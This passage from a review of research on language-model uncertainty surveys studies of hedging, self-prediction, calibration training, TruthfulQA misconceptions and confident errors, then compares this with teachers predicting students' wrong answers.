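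|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten samples | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | – |
| "70% Canberra, 20% Sydney, 10% Melbourne" | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| "Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne or Perth" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| "Canberra" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

The summary with percentages is faithful. The plain list names every city in the samples, but it is less faithful than "Canberra" alone because it adds Perth and gives all four cities equal weight. A model can therefore list the right distractors and still misreport its uncertainty.

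SelfReflect can detect fairly small faults in a summary. It rated a complete summary better than one that left out some possibilities and details on 94.2% of questions, while a language model that rated the summaries directly did so on only 47.9%. Its ratings also agreed with those of human raters almost as closely as the raters agreed with each other.

### Asking for alternatives or sampling them

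Kirchhof and colleagues tested 20 open models, including 16 chat models from the Qwen, Phi, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families and four reasoning models. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of three factual question sets. They asked each model directly for a summary of all possible answers, and also had the chat models reason about the possibilities first. In another condition, the model summarized samples of its own answers. The baseline was the model's most likely answer alone. The table shows scores for six of the models, multiplied by 1,000.

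| | Single answer | Asked directly | Reasoned first | Summarized 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning model) | 93 | 96 | – | 85 |

The direct request gave a better score than the single answer for only two of the 20 models, by one point each, and a worse score for 15. Summarizing 20 samples gave a better score for 19 models and the same score for the smallest model. On a subset of questions, Qwen2.5 72B's summaries of its samples were about as faithful as summaries that people wrote (88 against 90). Models are poor at describing the answers they would give, though they can evidently describe a set of answers they are shown.

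A summary that gives only one answer is hard to improve on because models often give the same answer every time they are sampled. Qwen2.5 72B did so on half of the questions, and Gemma 3 27B on 71%. Naming any alternative on these questions makes the summary less faithful. In a closer analysis of Qwen2.5 72B, the samples contained different answers on 46% of questions. On another 36%, the samples all agreed but the model named alternatives after reasoning, which is about two thirds of the questions where its samples agreed.

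Those extra alternatives may still be informative. DINCO improved on self-consistency partly because models can give high ratings to alternatives that rarely appear in their samples. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the right answer appeared in 71.3% of single answers, 74.1% of summaries written after reasoning and 76.0% of summaries of samples, though some increase is inevitable when a text names more answers. SelfReflect measures only faithfulness, so these results do not show whether a model is more often wrong when it names alternatives it never samples.

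### Hedges in ordinary answers

Most users never ask for a list of alternatives, so the only sign of doubt they see is a hedge such as "I think" or "might". Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured how useful these unprompted hedges are. They gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

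Models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, with a range from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedges were rare, but answers that contained one were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for the rest. The AUROC was 0.56, close to chance. For a yes-or-no signal, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two hedging rates, which here gives 0.57. Sadi and colleagues used three levels of certainty, but models rarely expressed the most assertive one.

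A hedge expresses doubt without naming a rival answer. The incomplete questions come closer to testing awareness of alternatives, because a model has to assume a missing detail before it can answer, such as which chief is meant before it can name a tribe. The models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of these questions. When they answered, they stated their assumption or mentioned the missing detail only 5.7% of the time. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

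The exact figures depend on how two raters classified the wording. They agreed only moderately about hedges at first, but agreed fully after rereading the definitions and rescoring the hedges. The models also ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. But *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) likewise found that most models' default hedges were poorly calibrated, and that improving them took explicit prompting or fine-tuning.

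### Whether models can anticipate their own answers

To list its likely answers without sampling them, a model would need some way to anticipate what it would say. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests this ability with the Second Chance Game. A model first answers a set of questions. In a new conversation, it sees one of them again and is told that its earlier answer was wrong and to choose a different one. The earlier answer is hidden, so the model can reliably avoid it only by working out what it would have said.

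Answers also change for unrelated reasons, such as a different prompt. Ackerman therefore ran a control in which the message said that the earlier response had been lost in transmission. If a model changed 20% of its answers in the control and 50% in the game, its score would be the 30-point increase divided by the 80 points possible, or 0.375. A model that always anticipated its answer would score 1.

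Many recent models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Some of that success may not involve anticipation, because a model could also score above zero by picking options at random, picking implausible ones or making its choices noisier. Ackerman checked for these strategies on two multiple-choice sets, using models that return token probabilities. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both sets that none of the three strategies could explain.

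When models changed their answer, they often moved to the option they had originally given the second-highest probability. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, Ackerman's interim report, gives rates between 43.5% and 73.1% for four models, compared with 33% for a random choice among the other three options. A model could show this pattern without being able to name its second choice in advance. Models were also more likely to change answers they had been unsure of. If they were anticipating their answers, they should have found a clear first choice the easiest to avoid.

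Another of Ackerman's experiments, the Delegate Game, tested whether models act on their confidence. A model could answer a question or pass it to a teammate whose record it had seen. After controls for visible signs of difficulty, the correlation between choosing to answer a question and having answered it correctly earlier never exceeded 0.3. Delegation often depended at least as much on features of the question and on the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. A model can therefore base its choice on how hard a question seems for people in general, even when that poorly predicts its own performance.

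Results from other studies are mixed on whether models have special insight into their own behaviour. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, asked models to predict, without reasoning, a particular word of their own response or the choice they would make in an ethical dilemma. Across the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. But *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found an average correlation of only 0.24 between models' predicted and actual rates of various behaviours, even when the models saw the exact test questions. When the predictions relied on a record of past behaviour instead, an outside model did better than the model itself (0.28 against 0.19).

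The tasks differ, and a model may have more insight into its next few words than into its behaviour over a whole test. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can predict it, but that this does not show explicit awareness of their own processing. Naphade and colleagues also chose tasks without a known right answer, so their results do not show that a model can foresee its own factual mistakes.

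### Training a report to match the samples

Developers can train models to describe their likely answers if the models cannot do so unaided. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and hedged each answer according to how many of the other samples agreed with it. They then fine-tuned the model on its own hedged answers. One trained model wrote, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." The hedge means that the model seldom gives that answer.

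Eikema and colleagues scored how closely the certainty of a model's wording matched the agreement among its sampled answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. OLMo2 13B scored 0.52 with an ordinary prompt, 0.58 when the prompt asked for hedges and 0.78 after training. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the question set. The researchers designed the method to improve how well the wording reflects the model's beliefs without changing those beliefs.

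Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state a number instead. They sampled several answers per question and calculated an entropy from how far apart the answers were in meaning. Using questions with known answers, they fitted a curve that converts this entropy into a probability of being wrong, *u*\*. The model then received a question and a fixed answer, reasoned about its uncertainty and stated its own probability of being wrong, *u*. The reward was

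$$R = 1-\max\left(0.05,\; |u-u^*|\right)$$

If the target is 0.30 and the model's stated value is 0.45, the score is 0.85. Any stated value within 0.05 of the target gets the maximum score of 0.95.

The baselines were the untrained model, with and without reasoning, and a model trained with a Brier reward, which depends on whether the answer is correct, not on the samples. The table shows results on trivia and search questions like those used in training, and on GSM8K math problems, which were new to the trained models.

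| | ECE, similar questions | AUROC, similar questions | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.420 | 0.519 | 0.322 | 0.538 |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Brier reward | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Entropy reward | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

Both kinds of training greatly improved ranking on similar questions. The entropy target produced much better calibration than the Brier reward, especially on GSM8K, but slightly worse ranking. The ranking may be worse because the entropy target, like other sampling signals, misses confident errors, which the Brier reward penalizes.

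The model learned to estimate the spread of its answers without sampling, and the correlation between its statements and the targets rose from 0.03 to 0.67. Its answers stayed fixed during training, so the correlation rose because the model reported their spread more accurately. However, it states only one number and doesn't name any alternatives.

### Training models to produce the alternatives

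Rewarding a model for the list itself could change which alternatives it produces. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one response, each with a confidence. For a set of *K* answers, the reward is

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{K}c_i-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-c_i)^2$$

where *cᵢ* is 1 if answer *i* is correct and 0 otherwise, and *qᵢ* is its stated confidence. Suppose a model gives three answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the second is correct. It earns one point for including the right answer and loses 0.29 for misjudging the three probabilities, which leaves 0.71. If it had given the right answer 0.6 and the first answer 0.3, it would have earned 0.91. The reward therefore covers both listing and weighing.

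One test was a medical task in which several diagnoses can fit the same patient. Another used questions with one right answer, but the researchers had removed some of the background text needed to answer them. The most useful baseline is a model trained to give single answers but prompted for three, because it uses the new format without the new training.

| | Diagnosis: correct answers per set | Diagnosis: first answer correct | Missing text: correct answers per set | Missing text: first answer correct |
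|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked for three | 0.41 | 16% | 0.20 | 15% |
| Single-answer training, asked for three | 0.49 | 32% | 0.23 | 17% |
| Single-answer training, sampled three times | 0.65 | 55% | 0.22 | 17% |
| Three-answer training | 0.77 | 43% | 0.27 | 19% |

Training models to give three answers produced more correct alternatives than the three-answer format alone, with a large gain on diagnosis and a small one on the questions with missing text. In the diagnosis experiment, the three-answer model trained on 25,000 cases, and only its training rewarded finding several valid diagnoses in the same case. It may therefore have learned which diagnoses the dataset groups together, which is knowledge of the task rather than of its own uncertainty. Its first answer was also correct less often than the single-answer model's.

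Three-answer training did not improve calibration on every task. On diagnosis, the ECE of the first answer was 0.01 after three-answer training and 0.02 after single-answer training with a confidence reward. On the questions with missing text, three-answer training gave the higher ECE, 0.31 against 0.13. Puri and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to give three confidences that add up to one, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. The tendency persisted after training, even though the reward penalized it.

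Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) address the same problem in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* by letting the model assign probability to "None of the above". Their prompt asks for all possible answers, with probabilities that add up to one. Without any training, this raised AUROC by 0.012 to 0.112 over a single stated confidence for all four models in their main comparison, on both multiple-choice and open questions. Removing "None of the above" lowered GPT-4.1's AUROC on open questions from 0.718 to 0.688.

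They then trained three smaller models with each format, rewarding a correct top answer and an accurate confidence in it, and most of the ranking advantage disappeared. For Qwen3-4B, AUROC on open questions was 0.748 with the full distribution, 0.752 with two guesses and 0.742 with a single confidence, but on multiple-choice questions the distribution still led the single confidence by 0.081. The full distribution's calibration advantage on open questions was much clearer, with an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.153 for two guesses and 0.254 for a single confidence.

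On HotpotQA, a set of open questions that require combining several facts, models tended to list more alternatives when they were less confident. After training, Qwen3-4B's lists included the right answer more often at most confidence levels, even though the reward covered only the top answer. Training can therefore improve the list as well as the probabilities. The format worked less well on olympiad problems, where asking the untrained Qwen3-4B for a distribution reduced its AUROC from 0.741 to 0.653, perhaps because mathematical reasoning usually leads to one result, with few natural alternatives. Training removed nearly all of this deficit.

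A model that lists better alternatives after training has not necessarily gained new knowledge. Puri and colleagues sampled 30 diagnoses per case from each of two models. The model trained to give three answers produced about eight different diagnoses, compared with four from the model trained to give one. Single-answer training tends to concentrate probability on one response, so the three-answer model may only have kept alternatives that the other model had stopped producing. Sampling the model many times before either kind of training would help settle this. If the additional correct alternatives already appeared in those samples, training would have made existing knowledge easier to report.

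## Tests on common misconceptions

Many wrong answers in the experiments so far were guesses about obscure facts, and guesses tend to vary. But a common misconception may appear many times in a model's training data, and the model may give the same wrong answer in every sample.

### Questions written to attract false answers

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. The researchers call such an answer an *imitative falsehood*, a false statement that a model tends to produce because similar statements were common in its training text.

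The researchers wrote candidate questions, tested them several times on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, which they did not test on the model. Each question has sets of true and false reference answers and a supporting source. To check the answers, one outside researcher chose between a true and a false answer on 100 questions and disagreed with the answer key on 7% of them. Another answered 250 questions with internet access and got 94% right, which became the human baseline.

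An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. "No comment" is therefore always truthful, so Lin and colleagues also scored whether answers were informative. GPT-3 did best with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, but even then only 58% of its answers were truthful, and 21% were both truthful and informative.

In a multiple-choice version, the researchers compute the probability the model gives to each reference answer, without having it write one, and score the share that falls on the true answers. This comes close to measuring how the model weighs true answers against false ones, although the probability of a sentence also depends on its wording. No model did significantly better than chance.

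Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model about a sixtieth of its size. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model wrote that you can't see anything in it, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on control questions with the same syntax but no misconception, which supports the explanation that they had learned the myths more thoroughly.

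That trend did not last. In 2025, the researchers released a binary version that pairs one true answer with one false answer for each of 790 questions. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models approach the human baseline on it. But the questions have been public since 2021, and *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) attributes the high scores on TruthfulQA to its presence in training data and also reports errors in its reference answers. A high score may therefore reflect memory of the benchmark. It also leaves few errors for testing a confidence signal, since a model that scores 94% on 790 questions gets only about 47 wrong.

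### Why repeated sampling misses a learned myth

If a model has learned that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, all ten of its samples may contain that error. Neither self-consistency nor semantic entropy can detect a confident error like this. Drawing more samples or raising the temperature helps only if the model gives the true answer some probability. Semantic entropy's AUROC of 0.58 on TruthfulQA is consistent with this explanation, and probes of hidden states did better.

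The way the questions were selected may explain part of this weakness. Lin and colleagues discarded the questions that GPT-3 answered correctly every time, where high agreement correctly signals a right answer. An invented example shows how much this can matter. A model answers 100 questions, and agreement is scored as 1 if all its samples for a question match and 0 if they vary.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | AUROC of agreement |
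|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 questions | 60 consistent, 15 varied | 10 consistent, 15 varied | 0.70 |
| After discarding the consistently right ones | 0 consistent, 15 varied | 10 consistent, 15 varied | 0.30 |

Both rows use the same model, but because of how the questions were selected, agreement goes from predicting correct answers to predicting wrong ones. In TruthfulQA, this effect applies fully only to GPT-3 and the 437 tested questions. Other models trained on similar text probably share some of GPT-3's confident errors, so their results may be affected too. A low AUROC on TruthfulQA shows that agreement fails to predict correctness on questions chosen to be misleading, but it is little evidence of how often users will meet such questions.

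### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

A model can also be consistently wrong about something it knows. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where a model answers a question correctly, then gives a confident wrong answer when the surrounding prompt changes. They excluded myths the model had learned, because a model that holds a false belief has no correct answer to override. The main tests put questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions to open Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

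The researchers first tested each model's knowledge. They gave it three worked examples and collected six answers to each question, one by always choosing the most likely token and five by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. They treated the answer as known only if all six exactly matched the reference.

They then asked the known questions again with a different introduction and one worked example. In the "Child" version, a pupil asks for help with a big school project. In the "Alice-Bob" version, two students take a hard test that Bob only needs to pass, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. The researchers counted a new answer as an error if it did not contain the reference answer, then excluded synonyms and close variants, which made up between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors.

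Finally, the researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two likeliest tokens, and semantic entropy over ten samples. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated equal-sized samples of right answers and errors. Between 10% and 40% of the errors fell on the "certain" side of the threshold. For example, the instruction-tuned Mistral model could correctly name Scholastic as the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, but after the Child introduction it answered "J.K. Rowling" with a probability of 0.99 and a semantic entropy of almost 0.

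Two of the six errors that Simhi and colleagues print as examples may not be errors. When asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, one model answered "species richness". This is the correct ecological term, but the reference answer is "biodiversity". Another model named Molly Parker as the actress who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The reference answer is June Lockhart, from the original series, but Parker played the role in the 2018 remake. Such cases may be uncommon. For the follow-up paper *HACK*, an overlapping team (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) manually checked 40 answers that had been marked as errors and found only one that was essentially correct.

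Confident errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model on TriviaQA, 36% of the questions with a confident error under either introduction had one under both, compared with 8% for random sets of errors of the same size. The model's least certain errors also recurred, with an overlap of 14%. The difference in overlap between confident and uncertain errors was smaller in models without instruction tuning. For Gemma on Natural Questions, the overlap was 27% for the most certain errors and 23% for the least certain.

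*HACK* repeated the experiment with more natural prompts. Across all prompt types, models gave wrong answers to between 3.7% and 13.9% of the questions whose answers they knew. Even instructions to be truthful caused errors. For example, Llama at first correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for meticulous accuracy. For four of the models, the next table shows the share of errors under the natural prompts that were confident.

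| | TriviaQA, token probability | TriviaQA, semantic entropy | Natural Questions, token probability | Natural Questions, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 17.6% | 11.2% | 39.6% | 20.0% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 22.4% | 22.8% | 28.7% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 27.4% | 14.9% | 30.1% | 19.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 24.8% | 20.7% | 28.7% | 24.0% |

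Across all models and measures, confident errors made up 9% to 43% of the errors. For Mistral 7B, combining the two sets of figures suggests that a natural change of prompt leads to a confident error, judged by token probability, on roughly 1% of the questions it knows in TriviaQA and 4% in Natural Questions. These errors are therefore fairly rare, but a user who trusts every confident answer will miss a good part of the model's errors. The published version of Simhi and colleagues' first paper reports that existing methods for reducing errors work worse on these cases than on errors in general.

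*HACK* checked that the models had the knowledge by adjusting their internal activations in a direction associated with correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of errors on TriviaQA questions that the models knew, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions they had failed every time. The difference supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, although most of both remained.

Measuring a model's awareness of rival answers could plausibly expose these errors. If a model has learned that Scholastic published the book, it may rate Scholastic highly when asked about that answer alone, and DINCO would then reduce its confidence in Rowling. But the changed introduction might distort that rating too. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty only in the answers the models gave, so their experiments do not show whether checking rival answers would help.

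### Wrong answers with probability left on the right one

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, examined how much probability a model gives the right answer as it starts to write a wrong one. They added up the probabilities of every first token that could begin the right answer. When the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, for instance, a model gave 0.24 to "Saint", 0.13 to "C" and 0.12 to "St", for a total of about 0.50. The most likely single token was "Mos", at 0.31, so the model began a different answer.

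Yeom and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. When the models answered wrongly, the right answer had a total probability of at least 0.2 in 16% to 47% of cases, and this share rose with model size. They conclude that larger models often have the right answer available when they make a mistake.

Their measure probably overstates this. In about 80% of these cases, the model chose a token that could begin the right answer, then continued differently. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", the probability of "Adam" is weak evidence that the model considered Smith. Cases like Saint Basil's, in which the chosen token could not begin the right answer, made up only 2.9% to 10.2% of all wrong answers.

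Sampling works well on the Saint Basil's example, because the model would begin the right answer about half the time and grouping the samples by meaning would reveal the disagreement. It works less well when one wrong token dominates. When the model chose a token that could not begin the right answer, that token's average probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest. It stayed at about 0.30 in models of the same sizes without instruction tuning. Instruction tuning therefore seems to make wrong answers look more certain, so repeated samples would show less disagreement.

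### Errors that rephrasing corrects

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use rephrasing to sort errors into types. They reserve the word "hallucination" for wrong answers that the model gives without expressing doubt. If any rephrased question, change of instruction or sampling setting leads to a correct answer, they call the error a *semantic illusion*. If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a *confabulation*. A separate category holds questions that the model never answers correctly but on which it expresses doubt at least once.

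The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. People who know that Noah built the ark often still answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on it. The Harry Potter error would count as a semantic illusion, since the same model named the publisher correctly under another prompt.

The rephrased questions must not contain hints. Kim and colleagues used 30 versions of each question and found that about ten gave nearly the same labels. The labels also stayed fairly stable when the sampling settings changed. A confabulation label is always provisional, because the model could answer one more rephrasing correctly, but a semantic illusion can never become a confabulation.

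Requiring only one correct answer makes it easy for a lucky guess to pass as knowledge. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly on each version of a question, independently of the others. The probability of at least one correct answer in ten versions is

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$$

The median rate of correct answers on semantic illusions was 17% for the Gemma model and 13% for the Llama model, so many of these labels rest on a few correct answers. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* counted a fact as known only if the model answered correctly six times out of six. The confident errors it reports are therefore much better evidence that a model can be wrong about something it knows, while a semantic illusion may involve something the model only partly knows.

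Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" only for arbitrary errors. Kim and colleagues use it for any undoubted error that no rephrasing corrects, whether the model repeats one myth or invents a new answer each time. By their definition, a model confabulates if it always says arthritis or if it gives a different birth year for an obscure actor each time, but semantic entropy can detect only the second error. Checking whether the wrong answers agree across rephrasings would distinguish the two.

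The researchers used these categories to re-evaluate 14 existing methods on two models. Error-correction methods worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, which were the hardest type to correct even with outside information. Error-detection methods flagged answers that expressed doubt more often than they flagged confident wrong answers. A detection method can therefore get part of its AUROC from answers in which the user can already see the doubt. Signals based on the meaning of the answers worked best for semantic illusions, and signals from hidden states worked best for confabulations. A learned myth that persists through every rephrasing belongs to the group for which sampled answers are least informative.

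### The "surprisingly likely" answer

Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, tried to avoid popular false answers by adapting the truth serum's comparison of actual and expected popularity to a single model. For a question *q* and a possible response *r*, the score is

$$\tau(r,q)=\frac{P(r\mid q)}{P(r\mid \text{"?"})}$$

The method divides the probability of each response after the question by its probability after a bare question mark, then chooses the response with the highest ratio. A shortened version of the question can replace the question mark, as long as it leaves out the crucial detail.

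Goel's example question is which Dutch city has the headquarters of the Dutch government. The answer is The Hague, but Amsterdam is larger and better known. If "Z" replaces the Dutch government in the question, Amsterdam is the natural guess. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| | Full question | Shortened question | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| The Hague | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4.0 |
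| Delft | 0.03 | 0.005 | 6.0 |

The ratio is higher for The Hague, the right answer, than for Amsterdam, because mentioning the government makes The Hague four times as likely and Amsterdam slightly less likely. But if Delft is also a candidate, it has the highest ratio, even though its probability is only 3%, because dividing by a very small number can give a poor answer a high ratio.

The score also has a weaker justification than the original theory. In the theory, people predict how others will answer the same question, so a famous mistake gets a high predicted share. The probability of a response after a bare question mark measures only how common the response is in general. It is high for Amsterdam, which is a likely answer to many questions, but very low for the claim that Adam and Eve ate an apple. Dividing by such a small probability does not penalize a myth specific to one question.

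Even so, the method often helped on TruthfulQA. Goel tested four sizes of GPT-2 and three of LLaMA-2 on the benchmark's reference answers, which average 7.6 per question. Choosing by the ratio improved overall accuracy by up to 24 percentage points over standard methods such as choosing the most probable answer. Some categories improved by up to 70 points, but others did not improve. The denominator does not measure how popular a particular myth is, so the gains may partly come from correcting for short or generic wording, which makes a response probable after almost any question.

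These models are several years old, with LLaMA-2 dating from 2023. The method requires token probabilities, as does the main version of DINCO. Accuracy measures whether the ratio picks better answers from a supplied list, but a confidence signal must indicate which answers to trust. One possible signal is whether the most probable answer also has the highest ratio. In the example, Amsterdam would fail this check, but The Hague would also fail if it were the most probable answer and Delft were still a candidate.

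### Choosing the true answer without the question

A model that picks the true answer in TruthfulQA may be responding to how the answers are written rather than recognizing the myth. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden, by looking for the odd one out and eliminating answers that paraphrased one another. The benchmark's creators responded with the binary version, which leaves no group of wrong answers to compare.

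Namjoo and colleagues found that the wording of answers in the binary version also gives clues to which are true. They described each answer by six surface features: number of negations, whether it starts with a negation, rate of hedging words, length, average word length and variety of vocabulary. A simple classifier using only these features correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false, where chance is 50%, and had an AUROC of 0.715. Without the count of negations, accuracy fell to 62.5%, the largest drop from removing any single feature.

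Negation is a clue because the truth about a misconception is often a denial. In the question about the forbidden fruit, the myth is that it was an apple, and the true answer is that the Bible does not specify the fruit. Removing every denial would make the questions less like real misconceptions. But if most of the true answers are denials, a model that prefers denials will get a score that overstates its knowledge.

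A stronger classifier can do better. Namjoo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to choose between the two answers without the question, and it was right 83% of the time. Surface features may not explain all of this accuracy, because many answers repeat enough of the question to be judged alone. For example, a reader can judge "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you may develop arthritis" to be false without seeing the question.

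A model that scores 85% on the binary version is only two points ahead of a small model that was not given the questions, so that score alone doesn't show that it recognizes myths. Showing this also requires a comparison with the question hidden, and pairs in which the myth is worded as a denial and the truth as a plain statement.

Namjoo and colleagues built such pairs for 131 new questions about misconceptions. They trained classifiers on TruthfulQA, using the internal representations of nine language models, and tested whether the classifiers could pick the true answer in each new pair. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B was right only 27% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance, so it had learned to treat the wording of a denial as evidence of truth. Training it on 476 TruthfulQA pairs selected to remove most of the surface clues raised its accuracy to 45%, still below chance.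 This change significantly improved five of the nine classifiers on the misconception questions, but it made no significant difference to any of them on another 131 factual questions with naturally written answers.

These classifiers learned from TruthfulQA's labels, so a chat model without that training may depend less on negation. Still, the results show that a classifier can succeed on the standard pairs with a rule that fails when the wording is reversed.

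Choosing between two supplied answers also does not test whether a model can name a myth itself. A researcher could use TruthfulQA's false reference answers to test this, by asking a model to answer a question and, in a separate conversation, to name the most common wrong answer. If the model answers that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis but also names arthritis as the common mistake, the two replies contradict each other, which a user can take as a warning without needing an answer key. A model that has learned the myth as fact would probably name a different mistake, and this check would miss the error.

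Such a test would need new questions, because a model that has memorized TruthfulQA could recite both the myth and the correct answer. Naming the myth would then seem to predict correctness well, even if it did not predict correctness on unfamiliar misconceptions.

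## Tests on predicting students' wrong answers

TruthfulQA uses false answers that its writers composed, but school tests record how many people chose each wrong answer. Researchers can therefore use school tests to check whether a person or a model can predict the most common error, and whether those who can are also more likely to know the right answer. Education researchers made this comparison with teachers before anyone tried similar tests on language models.

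### Teachers who know both answers

Sadler and Sonnert (2016), in *Understanding Misconceptions*, describe a study of 181 American middle-school teachers and 9,556 of their students, which they and three colleagues first published in 2013. Teachers and students answered the same 20 multiple-choice questions on physical science. The teachers also marked the wrong answer they expected students to choose most often. On 12 of the questions, at least half of the students who answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer. One of these questions asks what happened to the wax in a burned-down candle. Only 17% of students chose the correct answer, that the wax turned into invisible gases, while 59% thought it had all melted and dripped to the bottom of the holder.

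*The Impact of High School Life Science Teachers' Subject Matter Knowledge* (Chen, Sonnert and colleagues, 2020) used the same design with 78 biology teachers, 2,749 students and 29 questions. The table shows how the two kinds of knowledge overlapped. For physical science, it includes only the 12 questions with a strong misconception.

| Teacher's own answer | Predicted the popular error? | Physical science | Biology |
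|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | 40.7% | 46.7% |
| Right | No | 41.8% | 46.4% |
| Wrong | Yes | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Wrong | No | 15.5% | 6.0% |

In physical science, teachers predicted the popular error in 49% of the cases where their own answer was right, but in only 11% of the cases where it was wrong. When they predicted the error, they were right 95% of the time, compared with 73% when they did not. As a yes-or-no signal of correctness, the prediction has an AUROC of

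$$0.5+\tfrac{1}{2}(0.49-0.11)=0.69$$

The biology figures also give 0.69. They are less certain, because Chen and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that teachers predicted the popular error on an average of 31% of questions, which does not fit the 47.6% in the table.

Part of this link comes from how the researchers asked. A teacher who believes that the wax drips down has chosen that option as the right answer, so cannot also mark it as the most popular wrong one. Sadler and Sonnert found that most teachers who answered a question wrongly had chosen the popular misconception. Suppose that 60% of them had, and that no teacher knew anything about students, so the rest guessed the most popular wrong answer from the four options they had not chosen. About 10% of the teachers with wrong answers would then mark the popular error, close to the 11% observed. Teachers with right answers, also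 guessing among four options, would mark it 25% of the time. These two rates give an AUROC of about 0.58.

The real teachers who answered correctly predicted the popular error about twice as often as they would have by guessing, so they knew something about their students' thinking. But about half of the right answers came without a correct prediction, so a failed prediction is only weak evidence that the teacher's own answer is wrong.

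In both studies, students also tended to learn more when their teachers had this knowledge. On questions with a strong misconception, Sadler and Sonnert's students made moderate gains over the year if their teacher knew both answers, and small gains if the teacher knew only the right one. On the other questions, it was enough for large gains that the teacher knew the right answer. In biology, the advantage of knowing both answers was larger for more common misconceptions. It was absent where the misconception attracted 40% of all wrong answers, but where it attracted about 90%, students whose teachers knew both answers were 10 percentage points more likely to answer correctly at the end of the year than students whose teachers knew only the right one.

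Neither study assigned teachers to students at random, and Chen and colleagues did not observe what the teachers did in class. The results still support treating the ability to predict errors as separate from knowledge of the subject. This ability also seems specific to each topic. Sadler and Sonnert found that a teacher's grasp of electrical circuits and the misconceptions about them had little to do with how well the same teacher taught chemical reactions.

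### Solving the problem before inventing errors

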